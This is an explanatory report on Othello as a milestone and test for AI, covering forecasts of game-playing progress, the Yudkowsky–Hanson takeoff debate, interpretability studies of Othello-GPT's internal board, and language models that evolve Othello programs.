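Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), the first edition of an annual report on the state of the field, included a short list of areas where, by its account, AI had made significant progress towards human performance or beyond it. In the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019), the list had 18 entries, 11 of them games if the quiz show *Jeopardy!* counts as one.

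Othello is the first entry, dated 1980. The entry credits BILL, which won a national tournament for programs in 1989 and beat the highest-ranked American player, the later world champion Brian Rose, 56–8. It also mentions Logistello's six wins in 1997. None of these results is from 1980, when The Moor won one game against the world champion but lost the match.

BloombergQuint's *Artificial Intelligence Still Isn't a Game Changer* (2017), a column about the first AI Index, repeated the early date. It said a computer had beaten humans at Othello in the year the philosopher John Searle published his Chinese Room argument, which was 1980. The column called the step from Othello to poker, which a program won in 2017, "a quantitative leap rather than a qualitative one". That understates the difference, because the kind of search that works in Othello fails in poker, where cards are hidden, however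 much computing power is available.

The AI Index warns that the results on its own list "say nothing about the ability of the systems to generalize to other tasks". The list has no entry for AlphaZero or any self-taught Othello program. It records the first time a machine reached a given level, so it leaves out later programs that reached the same level by a different method, even if that method needs far less human help.

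The project by Eckersley and Nasser had a better format for recording what a program learned from. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, launched the project in 2017 to learn which types of AI the group should engage with on legal, political and safety questions. Eckersley and Nasser wanted each measure to state both the task a program learns and the kind of data it learns from. Othello entries could then have listed expert games as the data for the network of Liskowski and colleagues, and only the rules for OLIVAW.

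But the project's section on abstract strategy games has a graph only for chess and does not mention Othello. Eckersley and Nasser thought programs had largely solved such games already. They thought the remaining problem was to get a program to learn the rules of an arbitrary game from a written description or from examples of play. They also listed an unsolved measure of generality, in which a single system must solve every other solved problem in the collection.

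No forecast or benchmark from these years seems to have named self-taught Othello. The nearest thing is a broad rule from 2016. Brundage proposed that people should raise their estimate of how general modern AI techniques were if self-play alone proved enough to match AlphaGo, or if AlphaGo's policy and value networks gave superhuman play in other games. A strong self-taught Othello program counts as evidence under this rule, but so would one for checkers or Hex.

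### How long programs took to pass people

Lists of firsts date only the end of a process. The research group AI Impacts tried to date the beginning as well, by estimating how long programs took to get from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best human. Its estimates cover chess (AI Impacts, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*), Go (Grace, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*) and checkers (AI Impacts, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*).

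| Game | Beginner level | Superhuman level | Time between | Further progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years | at least 14 years |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 years | at least 3 years |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years | 13 years, until programs solved the game |

The end dates depend on the test used. For chess, AI Impacts chose the year in which the highest computer rating, 2,902, passed the highest human rating at the time, 2,851. The ratings come from separate pools of players, so they are only roughly comparable. Counting to Deep Blue's victory in 1997 would shorten the period to 40 years. In draughts, the program Chinook never beat the champion, Marion Tinsley, who drew six games with it in 1994 and then withdrew because of cancer. The early dates are even less certain, and AI Impacts calls its draughts data somewhat unreliable.

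Othello is not among the three, but a similar estimate for it would be about 20 years. Programs were winning single games against champions by 1980, so they must have passed beginners a little earlier, and Logistello beat the world champion in 1997. The time is shorter partly because people began writing Othello programs when computers were already much faster than in the 1950s and the basic search methods already existed.

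The four hours AlphaZero took to overtake Stockfish measure something different from the 49 years in the table, because AlphaZero came after six decades of research and used 5,000 specialised chips.

### The 2016 expert survey

A few months after the Lee match, the same group surveyed machine-learning researchers about when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks. For each task, the researchers estimated the number of years until it had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible when a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. The table gives the median answers for seven tasks that involve winning or learning games.

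| Task | 10% | 50% | 90% | Achieved by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | Yes |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2 | 4 | 6 | No |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2 | 5 | 10 | No |
| Learn Atari games in 20 minutes of play | 2 | 5 | 10 | No |
| Beat the best Go players after as many games as they have played | 3.5 | 8.5 | 19.5 | No |
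| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 5 | 10 | 15 | No |
| Match a novice at a randomly chosen computer game | 5 | 10 | 15 | No |

February 2023 was six and a half years after the survey. If we allow a laboratory a year to do the work, a fair test is to take the highest percentage each forecast had reached after five and a half years. These percentages add up to 2.7 expected successes, and there was one actual success.

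Seven tasks are too few to show that the researchers were bad at forecasting, and some of the failures are debatable. No major laboratory seems to have made a serious attempt at Angry Birds. DeepMind's StarCraft program ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players but did not reliably beat the best. Over the same period, AI reached several language tasks sooner than the median forecast, including answering open-ended questions well, which researchers had expected to take ten years. Part of the shortfall in games probably reflects where the laboratories put their effort.

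The Go task is closest to this report's question because it concerns how much play a program needs to learn rather than its final strength. The median forecast for it was early 2025, which has passed, apparently without a published program that does it. AlphaGo Zero needed 4.9 million games. A commenter on Yudkowsky's (2017) essay *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* estimated that a serious player who plays two games a day for 60 years plays about 44,000, so AlphaGo Zero used roughly 110 lifetimes of games.

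OLIVAW reached world-class Othello in about 50,000 games, which is close to a human lifetime of play by that estimate. If the survey had asked the same question about Othello, OLIVAW would nearly have qualified. But it also ran some 800 million simulations, which a game count doesn't include. Counting games leaves out much of human training too. Other commenters replied that strong players improve mainly by solving problems and analysing positions, and that the number of games they play matters much less.

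Individual forecasters also found games hard to predict. Brundage published scored forecasts for 2017 and was right about average Atari results. He also gave a 70 per cent chance of superhuman play at Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires long exploration before any reward, but that didn't happen.

### A self-taught chess champion

In July 2018 a question on a public forecasting site, Metaculus' *When will Leela Zero or some other self-learning chess engine win* (2018), asked when a self-taught program would take the world computer chess title. It drew 91 forecasters and resolved on 6 June 2019. The event behind this was probably the victory of Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project modelled on AlphaZero, over Stockfish in the final of a leading computer championship in May. (Leela Zero, the program in the question's title, plays Go.)

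AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish a year and a half before that, so forecasters already knew that self-play could produce such a program. They were predicting how soon people outside DeepMind could build one and win under tournament rules against opponents whose programmers had configured them properly. OLIVAW's developers were asking a similar question about Othello at the time.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

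The broadest conclusions people drew from these results were about AI in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist, had been arguing since 2008 about whether a single AI system might improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, an event Yudkowsky calls "foom". Hanson expected slower progress spread over many organisations, because he thought useful systems would need a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts.

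Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo Zero supported his view over Hanson's for three reasons. It became stronger without centuries of human Go knowledge, so such knowledge is a poor barrier to rapid progress. It came from one laboratory using a simple design, without a market of companies supplying components. And in about two years, computer Go went from programs that had not come close to beating a professional to clear superhuman strength. AlphaGo Zero did not redesign itself, however, and Yudkowsky had originally expected self-redesign to drive a sudden takeoff. He acknowledged that it was not a general AI, but argued that progress had still been faster and simpler than Hanson's view would suggest.

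Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat humans at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists and fitting lines to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. Software that does many things still tends to be a complicated combination of such tools, and programmers spend most of their effort managing the complexity. He saw no reason to think AlphaGo Zero was the last tool needed, or close to it. In his view, the best evidence on that question would be the complexity of systems that are both strong and broad, and a Go program is not broad.

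The argument about speed is weaker than it looks. Brundage had already noted that the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was about a year too early. Michael Bowling, a specialist in game-playing AI, told Brundage in 2015 that it would take at most five years, though other experts expected it to take another decade. Much of the apparent jump came from DeepMind using far more people and hardware than anyone had before.

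The Othello result is also weak evidence against the idea that one laboratory would pull far ahead. Norelli and Panconesi had a world-class program running on free hardware within about a year of AlphaGo Zero's publication. DeepMind's lead in Go came from its chips and engineers, but the method was public, and two academics could apply it to a smaller game.

Yudkowsky's argument about human knowledge is strong for Go but harder to extend to other domains. Another commenter on his post pointed out that everything worth knowing in Go follows from the rules, but nobody can work out facts about China without hearing them from other people. Self-play Othello is like Go in this respect. A perfect player needs enough computation but no information about the world, so success in Othello could not show that AI can do without human knowledge elsewhere.

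Language models later gave each man some support. In a comment on the same essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that GPT-3 repeated the pattern of AlphaGo Zero, because a simple design with a lot of computing power beat many specialised programs. GPT-3 had the kind of breadth that Hanson had said was missing. But language models get that breadth by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, while AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples.

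In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said one thing that could change his mind was examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. AlphaGo Zero was arguably such an innovation within Go. The two men disagreed mostly about how much can be inferred from a large jump in one narrow task about all the others, and another board game of the same type could do little to settle that.

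### Chollet on buying skill with practice

The AI researcher François Chollet raised the more basic objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a program's skill at a task depends on what its designers built in and how much it has practised, as well as on how well it learns. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, designers can give a program almost any level of skill, and its performance is then weak evidence of how well it can handle anything new. Chollet proposed measuring intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks.

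Takizawa's Othello program is an extreme example, since it never loses from the starting position but cannot learn. A match score doesn't show whether a program learned the game on its own or, if it did, whether it needed 50,000 games or 50 million.

A trained self-play network is less extreme but still narrow. OLIVAW's network takes only the standard board as input, while a human champion would immediately play a decent game on a ten-by-ten board.

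The best answer to Chollet is that we should examine the learning procedure, which is general within its class of games, rather than the individual networks it produces, which are not. AlphaZero's procedure mastered three games with almost the same settings, and other people have since used it on many more. Facebook AI's *Open-sourcing Polygames, a new framework for training AI bots through self-play* describes a single system to which a programmer can add a new game by writing one file. That system produced the first program to beat a top-tier human at Hex on a 19×19 board. None of these skills came from human expertise in the individual games.

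Chollet can reply that this class of games is narrow and that designers knew its features in advance. All these games have known rules, visible positions and simulations that need little compute, so the designers could arrange for unlimited practice before choosing a game. Brundage drew a similar distinction in 2016 between general approaches to building narrow systems and general approaches to building general ones. AlphaZero is an excellent example of the first, but Chollet is right that it doesn't amount to the second.

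Self-play looks more or less inefficient depending on whose games are counted. The commenter who estimated 44,000 games per lifetime multiplied this by 120 million players over history and got about 5 trillion games. AlphaGo Zero played 100 times as many games as one person, but only a millionth as many as all human players combined. A human professional learns from what those earlier players discovered, while AlphaGo Zero started without that knowledge. The total is a crude guess, and most of those games taught humanity nothing new, but a fair measure of efficiency would have to count some of them as part of the human player's experience.

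*The Othello AI Arena* (2025) uses Othello to measure adaptation. Systems get a limited time to adjust to a board they have not seen, and the benchmark scores how quickly and efficiently they adapt and how well they play. Early entries ranged from systems that quickly adjusted a few settings to ones that made simple attempts to learn by simulation how the new board behaves. Months of self-play on the standard board would help much less on this benchmark than in a match with Edax.

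### When another win stopped being news

In October 2017 it was still unclear whether AlphaGo Zero's method would work in other games. Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, thought it should work in chess with almost no changes and wondered whether DeepMind would show this within a week. Another commenter, gjm, doubted it, arguing that a fast conventional search should beat a slow neural network on equal hardware because chess has a small board, tactics usually decide the game, and counting the pieces gives a quick idea of who is ahead. Most of this also applies to Othello.

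DeepMind published AlphaZero's chess results less than seven weeks later. After that, people expected the method to work in any similar game, so each new success was weaker evidence. In information theory, an event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of information. Suppose an observer gave self-play a 50 per cent chance of producing superhuman Othello before AlphaZero and a 95 per cent chance after it. Success would have carried one bit before AlphaZero and only 0.07 bits after it. A failure after AlphaZero would have carried 4.3 bits.

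OLIVAW's narrow failure to become superhuman helps show how much computing power strong Othello play requires. Its developers used so little that the failure was not that kind of surprise. The results of MiniZero's experiments with tiny searches and of Braun's chess program are also interesting mainly because they took so little computing power.

The move away from simple victories had started before AlphaZero. AlphaGo had already beaten Lee, so the 2016 survey asked about Go only with a limited number of training games. Games with hidden information were also attracting attention. According to the AI Index, the poker program Libratus beat four top players over 120,000 hands in January 2017. The index's later entries include Dota 2 and StarCraft II, video games in which players see only part of the map. OpenAI's Dota program learned by self-play from the equivalent of 180 years of games a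 day, so self-play still worked with hidden information, even though AlphaZero's form of search did not suit such games.

Diplomacy adds negotiation and shifting alliances. A Metaculus question listed alongside the chess one is about when an AI will first prove superhuman at Diplomacy. The median answer from 101 forecasters is June 2027.

Newer benchmarks also withhold some of the information AlphaZero received at the start. In one from the research group Epoch AI, an agent gets the rulebook of a game with cards and a map, but must discover which objectives earn points. The best human player has found all 21. AlphaZero's form of self-play could not start on this game, because it requires knowing who won.

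DiG-bench (Discovery in Games) tests whether models can make discoveries in unfamiliar games. In August 2026, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 469* that some leading models succeeded 20 per cent of the time on a tier where individual humans had managed 100 per cent. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, guessed that AI would match humans on the benchmark by the middle of 2027, and that people should then expect AI systems to start improving themselves in earnest. Most people inferred less than this from AlphaGo Zero's results, and the inference holds only if discovery in games is a good stand-in for discovery in research.

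## Othello becomes a test of language models

Language models learn to predict the next word of a text, and since 2022 researchers have used Othello to study them. Some train a network to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves, then look inside it for a representation of the board. This network doesn't need to play well. Others ask a language model to write a program that plays Othello. How well the program plays measures the language model's ability to design a player.

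### A network that sees only moves

Researchers disagree about whether language models learn only which words tend to go together or also represent what the words describe. This is hard to settle with ordinary text because nobody can write down the exact state of the world that a paragraph describes. Othello is easier to use because anyone can find the exact board position by replaying the list of moves.

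In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-type network, called Othello-GPT, on such lists. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square where a player can place a disc. It has eight layers, each of which computes 512 numbers for every move in the list. The weights started out random, and the training data contained no rules, board or colours, so the network started with no information that c4 is closer to c5 than to h8. The expert-trained network of Liskowski and colleagues had an easier task because it received the current board as input.

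One version of Othello-GPT learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 games between people. The most accurate way to predict the next move in a random game is to spread the probability over all the legal moves, so a perfect version trained on these games would play Othello very badly.

In games it had not seen, this version's most probable move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. The version trained on human games had less than a hundredth as many examples, and 5.17 per cent of its predictions were illegal. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million games that left out one of the four possible opening moves. Its predictions were still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

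### Reading the board with a probe

Li and colleagues gave the network part of a game and recorded the 512 numbers that one layer computed for the latest move. They trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict from those numbers whether a particular square was empty, black or white. They did this for all 64 squares and every layer, and tested the probes on positions they had not used for training.

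A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the 512 numbers for each of the three answers and picks the answer with the largest sum. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer, so it can combine the numbers in more complicated ways. These are the error rates at the best layer of each network:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on human games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
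| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time. The probes do better even on an untrained network, because its activations still contain some information about the players' moves.

A nonlinear probe can do some computing of its own. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board state. The high error rate on the untrained network is some evidence against this. A probe also can't show whether the information it finds in a layer affects the network's predictions.

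### Changing the board inside the network

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses its internal board by changing that board. To turn a white disc on e6 black, for example, they adjusted the 512 numbers in small steps, each in the direction that most increased the probe's probability of a black disc there. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers still receive information from earlier moves and can partly restore the original disc. Then they had the network predict the next move.

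If the network relies on the internal board, its predicted moves should be legal on the altered board. When that board had ten legal moves, for example, Li and colleagues took the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves left out. Each wrong move counted as two errors, because it took the place of a legal one. Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors, or about one wrong move in every 17 positions, compared with 2.68 errors for its original predictions.

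The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce, averaging 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. This is the best evidence in the study, because the network can't have learned a suitable response to an impossible board from its training games.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery to finding two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches an Othello game in progress, which suggests that whoever has been calling out the moves must be keeping track of the board. In this comparison, the intervention is like swapping one seed and hearing the next call change.

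### "Mine" and "yours"

The earlier linear probes failed because they labelled pieces as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. At the best layer these probes were 99.6 per cent accurate, while linear probes for black and white stayed at about 75 per cent.

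Othello-GPT encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player to move, which makes sense because the flipping rule is the same for both sides. A black disc is "mine" when Black is to move and "yours" when White is. Its colour is therefore an exclusive-or, as in Nim, of whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and no single weighted sum can compute an exclusive-or. OLIVAW's designers built in the same encoding by swapping the colours whenever Black was to play, whereas Othello-GPT learned it from the game records.

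The result also makes it much less likely that the probe itself computes the board position. A weighted sum is too simple to replay a game and flip the discs, so most of that computation must happen inside the network.

Changing the board became simpler too. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of one fixed set of numbers, the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", to each layer:

new numbers = old numbers + α × direction,

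where α sets the size of the change. Flipping a disc this way led to 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the change. Erasing a disc led to 0.02 errors.

Researchers could also explain part of how the network builds its representation of the board. A square stops being empty once its name appears in the list of moves, and a probe could identify occupied squares with 98.9 per cent accuracy partway through the first layer. Some parts of the network collect information only from the current player's moves, and others only from the opponent's. The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), later work found a linear representation of the board even in single-layer networks, and a clearer one in deeper networks.

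### How complete is the board?

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network simply works out the board and then uses it to find the legal moves, in which case the board would be correct in an earlier layer than the moves. They compared the first layer at which the probes identified all 64 squares correctly with the first at which the network got all the legal moves right. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes correct in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. It still happened when they required only 90 per cent of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that made the legal moves possible.

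Late in the game, most of the board is full and a growing share of the empty squares are legal moves. Othello-GPT may therefore use shortcuts, such as checking whether an empty square has enemy discs around it, but it still seems to use its internal representation of the board. When Nanda and colleagues altered that representation after move 30, the network averaged 0.11 errors in predicting the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 1.99 without the change.

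Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, each model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When trained on only 2,000 games, the models did so between 34 and 77 per cent of the time, so they needed a great many examples to learn a short set of rules.

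When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 3 and 6 per cent, even with all the training data. Yuan and Søgaard take this as a sign of difficulty with planning. That explanation is strange, because once a model has added its first move to the list, choosing the second is the same task. A model that tracks the board reliably should do about as well the second time. The result is therefore some evidence against a complete board model, though its cause is unclear.

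Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a linear mapping that would convert one model's internal numbers into another's. The models were very similar, and some mappings were up to 99 per cent accurate even without matched examples to learn from. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence for a board model than the probes. However, they compared the models' last layers, which feed directly into the predictions. Models that predict the same legal moves almost perfectly would probably be similar there even if they had worked out the moves in different ways. The interventions are better evidence because they change the model's internal representation of the board and measure the effect on its predictions.

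A probe's score can also look better than it is if much of the answer is obvious from the list of moves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is what simple information already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg applied this test to well-known claims about what language models represent and found that the text itself largely explained some of them. The results of Nanda and colleagues allow a rough calculation for Othello. Guessing the most common state of each square at each stage of the game is right 61.8 per cent of the time, which can serve as the floor. The moves determine the board exactly, so the ceiling is 100 per cent. The best linear probe for "mine" and "yours" is right 99.6 per cent of the time, so it recovers (99.6 − 61.8) / (100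 − 61.8), or about 99 per cent, of the gap between floor and ceiling. This is a lenient test, because a floor that also used the moves played would be higher.

Separate probes for each square may still miss how the network organises the board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that independent probes do not capture the distinction between the concepts of square and colour.

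These results support the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves. They are weaker evidence about models trained on ordinary text. Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million records of a game with 64 squares and one rule for flipping discs, while a news article leaves out most of the facts about the events it describes.

### Evolving search and heuristics separately

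Language models can also write the kind of program that Rosenbloom and Buro wrote by hand. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve repeatedly picks a program that has scored well, uses a language model to revise its code, runs the new version and records its score. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used this method with Gemini 3.5 Flash to produce players for 50 games.

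Each player has two parts, search code and heuristics, which were evolved separately. The search code is a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) and is the same for every game. The heuristics are specific to one game and supply the policy and value, as AlphaZero's neural network does.

If the two parts evolved as one program, a mediocre search could look good because it came with accurate heuristics. Li, Schultz and colleagues therefore test new heuristics with a fixed reference search that uses AlphaZero's rule for choosing moves. They rate a new search by how much of the remaining room for improvement it gains over the reference, using the same heuristics:

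gain = (new result − reference result) / (best possible result − reference result).

If results run from −1 to +1 and the reference search averages 0.2, a new search that averages 0.6 has gained 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, or half the available improvement. Dividing by the possible gain puts easy and hard games on the same scale. When the programs stop improving against an opponent, the best of them becomes the next opponent. This resembles self-play, except that it changes code instead of a network's weights.

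### The test against Egaroucid

For Othello, Li, Schultz and colleagues tested the resulting players against the conventional program Egaroucid, which they set to levels 1, 7 and 15. They also paired the evolved search with a neural network in place of the heuristics. Each figure is the average score over five separate runs of the evolution, with a draw as half a win:

| Simulations per move | Search with heuristics, against level 1 | Search with network, against level 1 | Search with heuristics, against levels 7 and 15 |
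|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32.2% | 2.7% | 0% |
| 200 | 33.7% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 400 | 40.6% | 1.6% | 0% |
| 800 | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 1,600 | 39.6% | 1.6% | 0% |

The evolved players did better at Othello than at any of the other seven board games in the test, but they still lost on average to Egaroucid's weakest setting, which puts them far below the level of a strong conventional program.

Individual runs varied widely around these averages. With 1,600 simulations, the best run scored 86 per cent against level 1 and the worst scored zero. The best run's code changes its evaluation smoothly during the game and calculates parity in each quarter of the board. In the worst run, the evaluation saturates, giving many different positions values close to −1 or +1. Deeper search then doesn't help much, because good positions and slightly better ones get nearly the same value. Another run's code switches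 abruptly to counting discs when ten squares are left, which makes lines of play on either side of that point hard to compare.

All the games began from the usual starting position. Each pairing had at least 100 games, but some may have been very similar, so they may provide less evidence than the same number of distinct games would.

### Why this does not rank AlphaZero

Li, Schultz and colleagues trained the network in this test with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) rather than in the AlphaZero style, so its poor results in the table may not apply to neural networks in general. PPO makes moves more likely if they led to better results than expected, but it limits how far each round of training can push a probability. With their settings, if a move starts a round with a probability of 10 per cent, PPO stops pushing it up once it reaches 13 per cent. AlphaZero's network instead learns to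 match the choices of a search.

The network was also small, with four residual blocks, and Li, Schultz and colleagues say that their networks are "not scaled, compute-intensive AlphaZero-grade models". Without search it was weak, scoring 4 per cent against the evolved heuristics. With a search of 400 or more simulations, it won about nine games in ten against the same network without search.

The result also cannot be compared with OLIVAW's, because Norelli and Panconesi used Edax as the opponent. A fair comparison with AlphaZero's method would require a network like OLIVAW's or MiniZero's to play Egaroucid at the same levels.

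### Choosing among a language model's edits

*Overcoming the Weakest-Link Effect in LLM-Driven Program Optimization via Heterogeneous Edit Recombination* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses Othello to test HERO, a different way of improving programs. HERO gives a language model the task and the current program, but not the program's score, and the model proposes several small edits to separate parts of the code. HERO then tests combinations of these edits and keeps the best one.

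Suppose three edits would change a program's win rate by +5, +3 and −10 percentage points, and their effects add up. Applying all three would lower the win rate by 2 points, so a method that accepts or rejects the whole batch would reject two good edits. HERO would keep those two and gain 8 points. Three edits have only eight combinations, but ten have 1,024, so HERO tests a sample when there are too many.

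After 60 rounds with the language model Qwen-Plus, HERO's Othello program won 97 per cent of its games against an easy opponent and 85 per cent against a hard one. Fu and colleagues compared it with two other methods that evolve programs, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve. These are the win rates against the hard opponent with three language models:

| Language model | HERO | ShinkaEvolve | OpenEvolve |
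|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 85% | 10% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 95% | 28% | 26% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 93% | 60% | 65% |

When Fu and colleagues removed the step that chooses among the edits, HERO's win rate with Qwen-Plus fell from 85 to 44 per cent, so choosing individual edits seems to matter a lot. The language model matters too, since OpenEvolve's win rate rose from 15 to 65 per cent when it used a different one.

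These figures don't measure how strong the Othello programs are, because Fu and colleagues designed both opponents themselves and say little about them except that they use different strategies. A program that wins 95 per cent of its games against the hard opponent might still lose every game to Edax at a shallow search depth.

### What a language model already knows about Othello

Othello-GPT began with random weights, so all its information about the game came from its training games. A general language model has very probably been trained on Othello strategy guides and the source code of programs such as Edax. When it writes an Othello program, it isn't starting from zero knowledge, even if the prompt contains only the rules. The best evolved program in the Egaroucid test used parity and adjusted its evaluation to the stage of the game, as Logistello did. We can't tell from its score whether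 Gemini worked these ideas out, found them by trial and error or reproduced them from its training data.

HERO's language model never receives a score, so its suggestions have to come from prior knowledge. Fu and colleagues give "protect corners" as an example for Othello, and they acknowledge that feedback may be essential for tasks where the model has little such knowledge. Their Othello result is therefore evidence that HERO can turn familiar advice into a working program, but not that it can discover strategy.

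Yuan and Søgaard found that language models trained first on ordinary text were often worse at predicting legal Othello moves than models that started from scratch. GPT-2's error rate on human games was 13.6 per cent with text training and 5.6 per cent without it. But predicting moves from a list is very different from writing an evaluation function, where published advice applies directly.

Li, Schultz and colleagues warn that familiar games carry a risk of "implicit benchmark contamination". They also tested their search code on 360 newly generated games, and on average it ranked above the reference search in 70 per cent of them. This is good evidence that the search code works beyond well-known games, but it can't show where the Othello heuristics came from. A more direct test would be to have the same language model write players for standard Othello and for a variant with unfamiliar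 rules, such as one in which the player with fewer discs wins. If its players were much weaker in the variant after the same amount of testing, remembered strategy would be a likely reason.
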